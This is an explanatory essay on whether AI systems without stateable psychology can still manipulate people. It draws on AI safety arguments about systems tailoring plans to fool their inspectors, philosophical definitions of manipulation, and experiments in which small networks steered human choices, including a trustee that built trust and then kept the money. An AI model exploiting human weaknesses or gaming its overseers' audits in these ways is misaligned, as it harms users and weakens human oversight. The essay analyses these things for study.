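# Can an AI system manipulate people without being able to state any psychology?

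## What is the question, and where does it come from?

A human-blind system is an AI system designed to have no usable knowledge of people. AI safety researchers have discussed building such systems since at least 2019. One attraction is protection against manipulation, because a machine that does not understand people should have trouble deceiving them, pressuring them or playing on their weaknesses. This seemingly sensible argument depends heavily on what "understand" means.

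The program that picks the next clip in a video feed has no language, so it would fail any psychology exam. It couldn't say, for example, whether people dislike losses more than they like equal gains. Yet it may keep a tired person scrolling for an hour after she meant to go to bed, and do the same to millions of others with a different sequence of clips for each. It therefore seems rather good at influencing people, even though an exam would suggest that it is ignorant of them.

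Whether the feed manipulates anyone depends partly on the definition of manipulation. Either way, the contrast raises a doubt about human-blind systems. A system that can't state any facts about human psychology might still exploit human weaknesses, using a skill it learned from data or from people's reactions.

### The proposal to leave people out

The best-known argument for human-blind systems comes from *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar, then at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any kind of intellectual work. Most plans for making AGI safe involve a human model, which is any representation of human thought, preference or behaviour inside an AI system. Typically the system learns what people want from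 what they say, choose or approve of, and then tries to provide it. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more research on systems without human models, though they did not think their arguments decisive. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, published the same month, takes the opposite view and argues that anyone who wants to train AI to do what humans want has to study humans, including their biases and emotions.

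Kumar and Garrabrant's main worry is about checking a system's work. Suppose engineers want an AGI to design the mass transit system of a new city. They test it in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, on made-up data about a city, and then on stranger made-up data to see whether it still works. The system produces reasonable-looking plans, with metrics and arguments attached. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the engineers should build one depends on whether the system models people. The engineers want a good transit system, but they can only check whether a plan looks good to them in the time they have. If the system models transit but not the engineers, a plan's looking good is decent evidence that it is good. If the system also models the engineers, it may have tailored its plans to win their approval. To the extent that a bad plan that looks good is easier to produce than a good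 plan, the engineers should expect to be fooled.

The reasoning is about P(good | looks good), the probability that a plan is good given that it passed inspection. As an invented example, suppose that 20 of every 100 plans are good and that all 20 look good. If the system knows only about transit, perhaps 10 of the 80 bad plans also look good, so a plan that passes has a 20/30, or two in three, chance of being good. If the system also draws on what impresses inspectors, perhaps 60 of the 80 bad plans look good, and the chance falls to 20/80, or one in four. This happens even though the inspectors are as careful as before, because what impresses them now shapes the plans they inspect.

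Kumar and Garrabrant describe this in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The more mutual information between a system's outputs and its auditors' judgement, the less useful an audit is. They compare this to teaching to the test, where a student who practises on past papers gets a higher mark, but the mark becomes a worse measure of how well she understands the material. Leaving out human models does not fully solve the problem, because engineers who reject odd designs and repair the system are also selecting for whatever gets past them, but Kumar and Garrabrant consider that pressure weaker.

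The same argument covers other things people would want to catch a system doing, such as breaking into computers, hiding its activity or manipulating its operators. Such things, they write, are "much easier with access to a good psychological model of humans", because a system can use the model to predict which mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook. They also argue that a bug could turn human modelling into manipulation. Engineers who aim at one design and make a mistake will end up with a similar one, so they should aim at a design where all the similar designs are safe too. Human modelling, they argue, lies very close to human manipulation "in design space", because a system with accurate models of people needs only a small change to start using those models against them.

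One early critic thought this argument would also rule out harmless systems. For example, a data scientist at a police department might use logistic regression, a simple formula that turns a few facts about a case into a probability, to predict which crimes detectives will solve. The formula has to contain some information about what makes a crime hard to solve, but nobody would tell her to drop the project because its design is too close to that of a system that commits the perfect crime.

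That seems right for a regression on its own, which produces a number but has no goal and chooses no actions. But somebody could easily write a program that generates burglary plans, scores each one with the regression and keeps the plan with the lowest predicted chance of detection. All of the program's information about detectives would come from the data scientist's formula. So how close prediction is to exploitation seems to depend on the system around the predictor, and in particular on whether it uses the predictions to select actions.

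Garrabrant later gave a different version of the argument in a February 2021 debate with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, which Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. He still thought that a system which models people might slide into manipulating them, but he now cared most about whether an overseer who looks inside the system can tell modeling from manipulation. He guessed that with twenty years of serious effort, researchers might learn to distinguish a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people. He saw no hope of their distinguishing a system that is trying to manipulate a person from one that models the person for legitimate reasons. If overseers can make only the first distinction, they should keep the system from thinking about people at all. This version of the argument applies to large networks that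 nobody can read, so the police regression, whose handful of coefficients anyone can read, is not a counterexample to it.

Shah was more optimistic about oversight, but his main reply was about where a system's information about people comes from. He suggested rating how much a system models people from 0 to 10, and argued that the rating depends mostly on what the system is for, and less on where its training feedback comes from. A system that does physics will mostly learn physics, even if people grade its answers. He gave sales and marketing as the opposite case.

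During the conversation, Shah came to agree that people put much more information about themselves into a system when they grade the process by which it reached its results as well as the results themselves. He put the increase at tenfold for a physics system, a number he admitted making up, and at about 1 per cent for a marketing system, because that system is full of information about people anyway. He still would not have put resources into human-blind systems, which he expected to be far less useful. He also doubted that they would stay blind. A science system much smarter than people, if it had goals of its own, might seek more resources and would then have a reason to start learning about humans.

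If Shah is right about tasks, the video feed belongs near the marketing end of his scale, even though it has never processed a sentence of psychology. Nothing Kumar and Garrabrant wrote implies otherwise. Their example of a human model is a machine-learning model that predicts whether people would approve of a described outcome. Such a model cannot state any psychology. They also warn of implicit human models, because even an abstract puzzle carries information about whoever designed it. So the ignorance they have in mind is much stricter than being unable to pass a psychology exam, which is just the easiest test to give.

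### Knowing how and knowing that

The exam measures *declarative knowledge*, which is knowledge that a system can state when asked, such as "people dislike losses more than they like equal gains". The feed has *procedural competence*, a learned ability to act effectively, whether or not the system can say how or why its actions work.

Philosophers usually trace this distinction to Gilbert Ryle. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), he imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The stupid player memorises them and can recite them on demand, but still plays stupidly. People can also argue well without ever having heard of formal logic. Ryle's other examples of know-how include cooking omelettes and persuading juries. He thought that such knowledge shows itself in what a person does, and he supported this with a regress argument.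 If every intelligent act had to begin with considering a rule, then considering that rule, which a person can also do intelligently or stupidly, would have to begin with considering another rule, and nobody could ever get started.

Michael Polanyi, another philosopher, also observed that people can know more than they can tell. *Tacit Knowledge Extraction via Logic Augmented Generation and Active Inference* (2026) applies this idea to technical procedures, where the written steps leave out tools, assumptions and warnings that an experienced worker supplies without thinking.

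It is possible to know the rules for a task without being able to apply them, and the reverse is also possible. In tests for *InvestPhilBench* (2026), language models behaved a little like Ryle's stupid chess player. They could reproduce descriptions of the investor Warren Buffett's rules, but had trouble with the order of the rules and the conditions for ruling an investment out. A human-blind system that manipulates people would need the opposite, skill without the facts. There is some evidence that humans can have such skill, at least for simple tasks. In *The Facilitation of Cognitive Procedures is not Dependent on Maintenance of Declarative Memory Elements*, people who had practised sorting things into categories later gave more correct answers per minute about those categories, even when they could not recall the category's name.

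Some philosophers hold that know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts, a position called intellectualism. *Knowing How* (Stanley and Williamson, 2001) argues for this view. Roughly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, a woman knows how to swim if she knows of some way of swimming that she could swim that way, and she also grasps that way practically. She doesn't meet the second condition just because an instructor points at another swimmer and tells her that she could do that too.

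Intellectualists hold that all skill is knowledge of facts, which implies that a skilled manipulator must know facts about people. But they do not generally claim that people can put everything they know into words, so even a thorough exam might not reveal those facts. In *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, Stanley and Krakauer (2013) say explicitly that knowledge need not be verbalisable to count as knowledge. Their main case is H.M., a patient who could form no new memories of facts after brain surgery but still got better, over ten trials, at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror. Neuroscientists took this as proof that motor skill does not need knowledge of facts. Stanley and Krakauer disagree. H.M. needed fresh instructions every time before he could do the task, so they think he had improved the precision of his movements without acquiring a complete skill.

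They may well be right about H.M., but that doesn't help the examiner. Ryle holds that skill is something other than a stock of facts, and the intellectualists hold that it involves facts the skilled person may be unable to express. On either theory, a system that is good at handling people could fail the exam.

Both camps also recognise something weaker than know-how. The encyclopedia describes a woman called Susie who tries to annoy Joe by smoking. Joe does not mind the smoke, but he cannot stand the way she taps on her cigarette pack, which she does whenever she smokes and never notices. Susie annoys Joe reliably, but it would be odd to say that she knows how to annoy him, because she is wrong about why he is annoyed. If something rewarded her each time Joe winced, she would probably tap more, and she could still believe that the smoke was what annoyed him. Much of machine learning works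 in roughly this way.

### Facts, tacit models and bare policies

In machine learning, a *policy* is the rule, usually learned, that a system uses to pick an action in each situation. Researchers often write it as π(a | s), the probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*. For the video feed, *s* might be the last twenty clips and how long the viewer spent on each, and *a* might be the next clip.

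In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. For a video feed, the reward could be the number of seconds watched. At first the feed chooses clips more or less at random. When a clip holds a viewer for longer than expected, the algorithm changes the system's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that similar clips become more likely in similar situations. After many millions of rounds, the feed might strongly tend to play something soothing after something upsetting. No programmer wrote that rule, and the training didn't require anyone to know why it works. Clicks, viewing times, ratings and rejections are all *feedback channels*, routes by which human reactions shape a system.

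Systems with the same skill could still differ a lot on the inside. A system might have facts it can state. If it has language, it might explain that upset viewers look for comfort. It might instead have a *tacit model*, which is information about how people react that is stored in its parameters and affects its behaviour, but that it does not state. For example, the feed might estimate how long this viewer would stay with each of a thousand clips, then play the clip with the highest estimate. It is predicting a person, though it cannot say anything about her. Finally, a system might have a *bare policy*, which works without any representation of how people react. An example is an enormous table with entries of the form "after this pattern of viewing, play that type of clip". A real system could combine all three.

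A tacit model and a bare policy can look exactly alike from the outside. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, discusses a closely related problem using an account by the philosopher Martin Davies. For example, the behaviour of a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform to the rule that pointy ears mean cat, but perhaps equally well to the rule that slitted pupils mean cat. A picture of a floppy-eared dog with slitted pupils would help to decide which rule describes the behaviour better, but would not show that anything inside the network corresponds to that rule. Davies reserves the term "tacit knowledge" for cases where something inside the system corresponds to the rule and helps to cause the system's behaviour.

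One way to find out is to interfere with the internals. Budding describes work in which researchers edited a language model's stored association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris, so that it placed the tower in Berlin. The model then also said that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. An edit that spreads to related answers like this is decent evidence of an internal structure that represents the tower's location, and hard to square with a list of separately memorised replies. (Budding classifies knowledge by how a system stores it, so she would call the tower's location tacit knowledge even though the model can state it. In the terms used here it is declarative, because the model can state it.)

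The difference matters in practice. If the feed has a tacit model of how long people watch each clip, its owner could use the predictions for other purposes, such as showing an advertisement when a viewer is about to stop watching. A table that only lists which clip to play next would be much less useful for this.

A *verbal test* scores a system's answers to questions about people. It is a natural way to look for facts that a system can state, but it is less clear whether it can detect a tacit model, and a bare policy contains no beliefs about people for the questions to draw out. Anyone who wants to rely on human-blind systems therefore needs answers to two questions. First, is procedural competence enough for manipulation, so that a system with only a tacit model, or even a bare policy, could find and exploit human weaknesses? Second, how much does failing a verbal test show about what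 a system can do to people?

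## Can a system manipulate people without understanding what it is doing?

Some definitions rule out manipulation without understanding, because they require an intention to manipulate or some insight into how the influence works. Under those definitions, a video feed manipulates nobody, even if it keeps many people awake. That would settle the question about procedural competence before anyone had tested a system. The definition would make little difference to a tired viewer whom the feed keeps up until one in the morning.

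### What manipulation does to people

Most people would call guilt trips, flattery and nagging manipulative. These are neither force nor honest argument, but it is hard to say what else they share. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts the main theories into three rough groups. In the first, manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. In the second, it is trickery that gets her to adopt something faulty, such as a false belief or a fear out of proportion to the danger. In the third, it is pressure short of coercion, such as a friend's threat to sulk.

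Each family of definitions has trouble with some cases. If manipulation has to bypass reasoning altogether, few influences qualify, but if every non-rational influence counts, then so does dressing up for a job interview. Defining manipulation as trickery leaves out nagging, and defining it as pressure leaves out lies that put no pressure on anyone.

A system that understands nothing could do most of these things, because the theories are largely about what happens to the target. The feed could start the next clip before the viewer has decided whether she wants it, mislead her with a thumbnail or pester her with notifications. But the philosopher Claudia Mills describes manipulators as offering reasons they know are bad, disguised as good ones, and the feed has no such knowledge. Other philosophers require only that the target's new beliefs, feelings or reasons actually be faulty, and a feed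 can cause this without having any view of them.

### What the manipulator has to have in mind

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. A fuller wording adds that the influence is intentional. The feed meets much of this description. The viewer sees a clip but not why it came up, and the choice of clip exploits her tiredness. But the feed has no intentions, so the manipulator would have to be somebody who uses it. Its owner did ask for long viewing times, but if the owner didn't know that the feed achieved them by exploiting tired people, it is hard to say that anyone intended the exploitation. On this account, a system that exploits people is not manipulating them if it learned to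 do so in training and nobody noticed.

The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks that a manipulator needs only to aim at getting someone to do what he wants, and to be reckless about how he does it. He need not be aware of this intention. Kate Manne, another philosopher, gives the example of Joan, who buys extravagant presents for relatives she thinks neglect her. The presents are an attempt to make them feel guilty, though Joan does not consciously intend this. If asked what she was doing, she would presumably say that she was being generous. If Manne is right about Joan, even people can manipulate others without being able to say that they are doing it, let alone how it works.

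It is less clear whether the feed fits Baron's account. Its training favours long viewing times, which is something like an aim, but recklessness usually means ignoring a risk one could notice, and the feed has no notion of risk. Its owner fits the account quite well, since a company can want people to keep watching without caring much how the feed achieves this.

Michael Klenk, a philosopher of technology, drops the need for secrecy. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, points out that guilt trips can be perfectly obvious to the people on the receiving end. He also thinks that it would be odd if an act stopped being manipulation because the victim saw through it, since what makes it manipulative should be something that the manipulator does. In his own definition, M manipulates S if

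- M aims for S to do, think or feel something by means of some method, and
- M disregards whether that method reveals to S any reasons she has for doing, thinking or feeling it.

For example, a meditation app's reminders are not manipulative if the designers chose them because they show people why they might want to meditate, but they are manipulative if the designers chose them to get people to open the app and would have done so whether or not the reminders showed anybody a reason to meditate.

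The feed plays whichever clip it predicts will hold the viewer longest, regardless of whether the clip gives her any reason to stay up. Klenk notes that most AI systems cannot grasp causes, let alone what a reason is, and he suspects that such systems may be unable to influence people without manipulating them. On his view, then, the feed's lack of understanding is close to being what makes it a manipulator.

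The drawback is that this definition is very broad. It covers a good deal of ordinary selling, and parents who distract a toddler instead of reasoning with her. Klenk accepts this because he does not think manipulation is always wrong. It is also unclear whether something can disregard reasons it could never have considered. A beautiful sunset may keep someone on a cold beach without showing her any reason to stay, but it does not manipulate her, presumably because it has no aims. Whether the feed manipulates people therefore depends largely on whether it has aims.

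Some philosophers avoid the problem by dropping the requirement of intention. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* explains manipulated behaviour by an injustice, which need not involve anyone's intentions, and concludes that mere tools can manipulate people. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* also defends a concept of manipulation that doesn't require intention, partly by contrasting algorithms with a case in which a man called Daniel sees another person. That person's looks have nothing to do with how Daniel is likely to react to them, whereas what an algorithm shows people often depends on how they are likely to react. This seems a promising way to distinguish the feed from the sunset. The feed plays a soothing clip at midnight because such clips have kept people watching at that hour, but a sunset's colour doesn't depend on whether it keeps people on beaches.

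### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Computer scientists want definitions they can test. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four things a definition of manipulation might include, but does not settle on a definition.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. A causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to their effects, can show this. In the feed's diagram, one path runs from the choice of clip to the viewer's state of mind, then to how long she watches, and then to the reward. Because this path goes through her state of mind, the feed has an incentive to change it. The feed might never act on that incentive, for example because it had too little data to learn how. A system with no such incentive could also behave manipulatively by chance, for example if its settings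 were random.

That is why Carroll and colleagues consider *intent*. They count a behaviour as intended if it makes sense to see the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour will affect some goal. They deliberately make no claim about consciousness or moral status, and use intent to separate accidents from systematic patterns. Suppose the feed tries clips at random and one happens to exploit a grieving viewer. Without intent in the definition, this might count as manipulation even if the feed never did it again, which Carroll and colleagues think would be too lax.

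Even thin intent is hard to find in practice. One definition that they discuss, by the legal and AI researcher Hal Ashton, says that a system intends a result if

- it could have acted otherwise,
- it can observe when the result occurs,
- it foresees that its action will cause the result, and
- the result benefits it.

Another definition, by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, depends on whether the action was at least as good as the alternatives according to the system's own model of the world and its own goals. Applying either definition requires knowing what the system predicts. A chess program that searches through future positions represents its predictions explicitly, so people can read them. But any model of the world is implicit in the parameters of a language model, or of a system that learned by reinforcement which actions are rewarded without learning to predict their consequences.

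The problem is worst in the cases that matter here. A feed with a tacit model may predict that a clip will hold the viewer for another nine minutes, but it probably has no description of that result like "she is too tired to stop". Whether it intends to exploit her tiredness then depends on how finely one describes the result. Carroll and colleagues raise a related worry that a system may divide up the world so differently from people that its planning does not look like planning to influence a mind, even when it does influence one. A bare policy, the enormous table of viewing patterns and clips, predicts nothing, so on Ashton's definition it also intends nothing, even if it regularly exploits people.

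Another option is to look at behaviour. Zachary Kenton and colleagues describe agents, roughly, as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. Suppose soothing clips began to send people to sleep. A feed that was still learning would soon stop playing them at midnight, while a finished table would keep playing them. By this test, the table alone is not an agent, but the table together with the training process that keeps revising it is. So if such a system has any purpose, it may lie in the training.

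*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues disagree with Klenk and think that manipulation probably does require covertness. They argue that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. That seems wrong about guilt trips, whose victims often know what is going on and give in without being forced. Covertness is also hard to measure. Asking people whether a system influenced them encourages them to say yes, and even the system's designers may not know what it is doing.

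The last of the four, *harm*, requires a comparison with how the person would otherwise have fared. For a feed, the comparison could be with a random feed, a competitor's feed or no feed, and the answer may depend on which the researcher picks. Some manipulation may also do people good. Carroll and colleagues mention organ donation, where making registration the default greatly increases the number of donors because most people never get round to changing it.

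### Exploitation without a knower

Biologists have long described manipulation in creatures that understand nothing about their victims. John Krebs and Richard Dawkins argued in *Animal Signals: Mind-Reading and Manipulation* (1984) that many signals evolved because they make other animals act in ways that benefit the signaller. A male cricket, for instance, sings and a female walks to his burrow, so he does not have to drag her there. Krebs and Dawkins used "mind-reading" to mean only that animals predict each other's behaviour from cues. Any animal that can fake a cue can exploit another that relies on it.

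Some orchids manipulate wasps. The flower gives off the scent that a female wasp uses to attract males. A male tries to mate with the flower, picks up pollen and carries it to the next orchid he tries to mate with. Approaching whatever smells like a female normally serves him well. The orchid has no brain, so it holds no beliefs about wasps. Its scent evolved because plants that attracted more males left more offspring.

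Cuckoo chicks exploit the birds that raise them without needing to know anything about how those birds judge hunger. A young cuckoo in a reed warbler's nest needs about as much food as a whole brood of warblers but has only one mouth to open. In 1998 Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble reported that it makes up for this with very rapid begging calls, which sound like many hungry chicks. When they put a single blackbird or thrush chick of similar size in the nest, the warblers brought it less food than they would bring a cuckoo. When the researchers also played recorded cuckoo calls beside the nest, the warblers brought the chick as much food as they would bring a cuckoo.

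These cases show that trial and selection can find and exploit a weakness in how an animal responds to the world, without anything understanding that weakness. Reinforcement learning also works by trial and selection, but the comparison has limits. An orchid's trick took many generations to evolve and works on one or a few species of insect, while a feed can adjust to a single person during an evening. A system with a tacit model might also carry its skill over to new situations, which an orchid cannot do. Engineers choose what to reward and can be to blame for the result, whereas nobody directs natural selection. Human judgement is also much more flexible than a wasp's, and people can notice that something keeps fooling them, warn each other and pass laws.

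Biologists also use "manipulation" as a technical term that doesn't imply wrongdoing. Somebody who agrees with Susser and colleagues could accept everything about the orchid and say that it exploits wasps without manipulating them. That is a fair point about the word, but the wasps are still exploited, and a system's ignorance of what it is doing wouldn't by itself make it safe.

### What European law asks

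Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

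The word "effect" means that nobody has to intend the distortion, but "purposefully" seems to require intent. An introductory passage of the Act says that a provider need not intend the harm, and the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 extend the ban to techniques that a system learned by itself, for instance from manipulative examples in its training data. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, had already criticised a draft that contained both words and proposed defining "purposefully" in terms of behaviour. Their reading uses the thin notion of intent that Carroll and colleagues adopt, and would cover systematic patterns but not chance events.

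A separate clause bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, again by objective or effect, but only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The draft that Franklin and colleagues discussed also listed personality traits. The clause does not cover ordinary tiredness, and a lost hour of sleep is unlikely to count as significant harm. So if Article 5 does not apply to the feed, the reason will probably be the small harm rather than the feed's lack of understanding.

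### A working definition

From here on, *manipulation* means systematic steering that works through a weakness in a person's judgement. To be systematic, the steering must be repeated, and the system must do it because it has worked before or because something in the system predicts that it will work. "Works through" is a causal claim, which an experiment can sometimes test by removing the weakness. If the feed's midnight clips keep rested viewers watching just as well, the feed is probably not exploiting tiredness, and viewers may simply like the clips.

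A weakness in judgement is a tendency that leads someone to choose worse by her own standards, such as giving in to whatever is in front of her when she is tired. Defining manipulation in terms of such weaknesses is close to Noggle's recent theory that manipulation works by inducing mistakes, and it has the same difficulty, because people can disagree about what a mistake is. The definition does not count honest teaching as manipulation. For example, it excludes a program that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn faster, even though the program has a strong incentive to change what they believe.

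The definition doesn't mention intent, secrecy or harm, and stricter definitions would reclassify some cases. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from her. This doesn't require anyone to have planned it, but it excludes a chatbot that openly tries to make people feel guilty. Adding the thin notion of intent would exclude bare policies, and many tacit models couldn't be classified until somebody could read them. Requiring full intention, as Susser and colleagues do, would exclude every system with no intentions of its own, unless a person meant it to exploit people. Under that definition, a system that understands nothing could never be a manipulator, but its ignorance wouldn't make anyone harder to exploit.

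## How well can a program with no language steer people's choices?

A very simple program can steer people systematically, at least in simple laboratory games. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs that had no language and learned about people only from records of past games. The programs decided when a choice would pay off or when a signal would appear on the screen. In all three games tested, they moved people in the intended direction.

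Dezfouli and colleagues call these programs *adversaries*, though their aims need not be hostile. The researchers trained one to make the outcome of a game fairer.

### Practising on an imitation

Dezfouli and colleagues trained the adversaries on an imitation player because reinforcement learning is slow, though an adversary could in principle learn by trial and error on live players. The adversary for the simplest game trained for up to 900,000 steps, and a person who plays that game makes only 100 choices.

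The imitation is a recurrent neural network, which carries a short list of numbers from one moment to the next as a kind of memory. After each choice it combines the old list with what has just happened and computes a new one:

x_t = f(x_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1}, o_t)

Here *x* is the list, *a* is the player's action, *r* is the reward she got for it and *o* is what she now sees on the screen. A final step turns *x_t* into π_t(a), the probability that she will take each possible action next. Training minimizes the sum of −log π_t(a_t) over all the choices that real people made. A choice that the network gave a probability of 0.8 adds 0.22 to the sum, while one that it gave only 0.1 adds 2.3, so training pushes the network to give higher probabilities to the choices people made.

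These networks were tiny. Dezfouli and colleagues tried lists of 3, 5, 8 and 10 numbers, and chose 10 for the first game, 8 for the second and 3 for the third. None of the numbers has a label such as "impatient" or "trusting".

Next, the researchers froze the imitation and trained a second network, the adversary, against it. In the first game, the adversary receives the imitation's list of numbers and sets which choices will be rewarded next. It earns its own reward whenever the imitation makes the choice the researchers picked as the target.

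Finally, real people played. The imitation now updated its list from the person's actual choices instead of making its own, and the adversary used the list to set the next reward. Because the researchers supplied this predictor of people's choices, the experiment can't show whether a system trained without one would develop its own.

### Hiding rewards where nobody looks

The first game is a *two-armed bandit*, after the old name for slot machines. A player chooses between a left and a right square 100 times. After each choice, she sees a smiley face if she won a cent or a sad face if she won nothing. She never finds out what the other square would have paid. Before the game starts, the researchers pick one square as the target, and the adversary tries to get her to choose it as often as possible.

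The rules required the adversary to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not reward the target every time and the other square never. Once it had assigned all 25 to one square, that square gave no more rewards. If it fell behind, the program forced it to assign the remainder in the last trials. The two squares were therefore equally good over the whole game.

The imitation learned from the choices of 484 people who had played without an adversary. Another 157 people, workers on the online job marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, then played against the adversary. They chose the target 70 per cent of the time on average, whereas one might expect 50 per cent with equal payoffs.

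Dezfouli and colleagues looked at simulated games to find out how the adversary did this. In one game, the adversary starts by rewarding the target repeatedly until the player has settled on it. It then "burns" the rewards it must assign to the other square by placing them there when she is very unlikely to choose it. Meanwhile, it rewards the target only now and then, which saves rewards for later and hardly affects her choices. If she starts choosing the other square, it rewards the target more often until she comes back.

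An invented example shows how large the effect of burning can be. Suppose a player is committed to the left for half of the game, picking it 90 per cent of the time, and wavers for the other half, picking each side equally often. She will choose the right about 30 times. If the 25 rewards on the right were spread evenly over the game, she would find 7 or 8 of them, so about a quarter of her choices of the right would be rewarded. If they all fall in the half where she is committed to the left, she will find 2 or 3, or about one for every twelve times she chooses the right. The right side will then look much worse to her, although it holds the same number of rewards.

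In another simulated game, the player tended to alternate. When it tried the non-target square and found nothing, it usually went back to the target on the next turn. Although no programmer had written a rule about alternating, the adversary placed a reward behind the non-target square on exactly that turn, so the player kept checking that square and just missing the reward.

Arguably, none of this exploits a weakness in judgement. A player who has found many rewards on the left and few on the right has good evidence for choosing the left, and that evidence misleads her only because the adversary selected it. The same approach works even on Q-learning, a standard model of learning that uses a simple formula to keep a running estimate of each option's reward and more often picks the option with the higher estimate. An adversary trained on Q-learners got them to choose the target 73.4 per cent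 of the time.

This objection has some merit, and a comparison with a player who reasons perfectly would show how much. But the adversary relies on people settling on one option early and checking the other at predictable moments. A player could correct both tendencies, and in later data from the same game, people who divided their choices more evenly won more money.

### Lapses of attention and misplaced trust

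The second game tests whether people can hold back a habitual response. A player sees 350 signals in a row and has to press the space bar for a common signal, such as an orange circle, but do nothing for a rare one, such as a blue triangle. Nine in ten signals are common. The adversary can change only the order of the signals, and its reward depends on how many mistakes it causes.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained the imitation on 770 people who had seen the signals in random order. Another 139 people made an average of 11.7 mistakes against the adversary, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary placed more of the rare signals towards the end, when people in the training data were more likely to press by mistake. It did not put all of them there, probably because a cluster of rare signals would have kept people alert.

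Two extra mistakes in 350 is a modest effect, but the game is interesting because the adversary had no information about the person playing. Its only inputs were the number of the current trial and a count of the signals so far, and its output was the probability that the next signal would be a rare one. One could print the trained adversary as a table, so it was very close to a bare policy. All its information about human attention had come from training against the imitation.

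The third game tests trust. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units of money and can send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns a share of the total. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee, which could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the tripled amount. To get data for the imitation, the researchers had 232 people play against a trustee that repaid random shares. They generally invested more after a generous repayment.

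A greedy trustee therefore has to repay enough to keep the investor sending money, while keeping enough to profit. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible over the ten rounds. It learned to make high repayments at first, cut them sharply later and return nothing in the last round. If someone began with a very small investment, it returned up to 75 per cent in the early rounds, which encouraged them to send more. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than the random trustee had. A confidence trickster could describe this strategy in a few words, but the network had no language and represented the investor's past with only three numbers.

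The researchers trained another adversary to make the two players' final earnings as equal as possible. It also began by building trust, since it could not equalise earnings if the investor sent almost nothing. When she sent 10 of her 20 units, it returned around 30 per cent of the tripled amount, which left each player with about 20. In games with 155 people, the final gap in earnings was smaller than with either the greedy trustee or the random one. This adversary and the greedy one were trained on the same simulated investor, and they behaved differently because the researchers rewarded them for different results.

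### What the adversaries picked up

Dezfouli and colleagues think the tactics come from regularities in human choice that the imitation's parameters encode. They describe these regularities as "distilled, implicit generalizations of the traditional cognitive biases". This is easy to believe for some tactics. For instance, psychologists have long known that early experiences weigh heavily on later choices, and the adversary in the bandit game gave rewards early. But they left matching the tactics to known biases for future research, so the description is still a hypothesis.

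George, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Attractor Inversion*, investigated which parts of people's behaviour such adversaries change. They fitted networks with a memory of only four numbers to people's choices in a bandit game and a game of rare and common signals, then calculated the networks' *fixed points*. A fixed point is the preference a network would settle on if the same thing kept happening, for example if a player kept choosing one option and getting nothing.

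In the bandit game, the fixed point for unrewarded choices of one option moved from log-odds of −0.24 to +1.11 (probabilities of about 44 and 75 per cent) when an adversary controlled the rewards. The fixed points for rewarded choices did not move significantly. So the adversary seems to have influenced people mainly through their reactions to unrewarded choices, which would fit the tactic of rewarding the target option only occasionally.

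George and colleagues describe this result in two ways. In one abstract they write that the adversary changes only particular components of people's behaviour, and in another that it reshapes the "entire attractor landscape". The figures for the bandit game fit the narrower description better.

They also found that about 36 per cent of people resisted the adversary, and that a person's fixed point before the manipulation predicted how susceptible they were, with a correlation of −0.60. George and colleagues suggest using fixed points to audit companies. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's records and look for fixed points that have drifted outside the normal range. This could be useful because it would not require access to the company's program. However, people who play under a rigged schedule go through different sequences of wins and losses, so a fitted network's fixed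 points might move even if the people haven't changed. An auditor would have to rule this out before accusing a company of manipulation.

### How far the skill carries

These games are much simpler than most real decisions. A player in the bandit game has two options, sees one of two faces after each choice and can win a cent at a time, so she has little reason to think hard or to suspect anything. Someone deciding whether to take out a loan can ask a friend, wait a week or look up the lender.

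The adversaries' skill was also narrow, like the orchid's. When Dezfouli and colleagues set the adversary trained on the imitation of people against an imitation of Q-learners, the imitation chose the target only 55.2 per cent of the time. In the reverse test, the imitation of people chose the target 58.1 per cent of the time. Neither test used live players, but both figures are far below the 70 per cent or more that each adversary achieved against the kind of player it had trained for.

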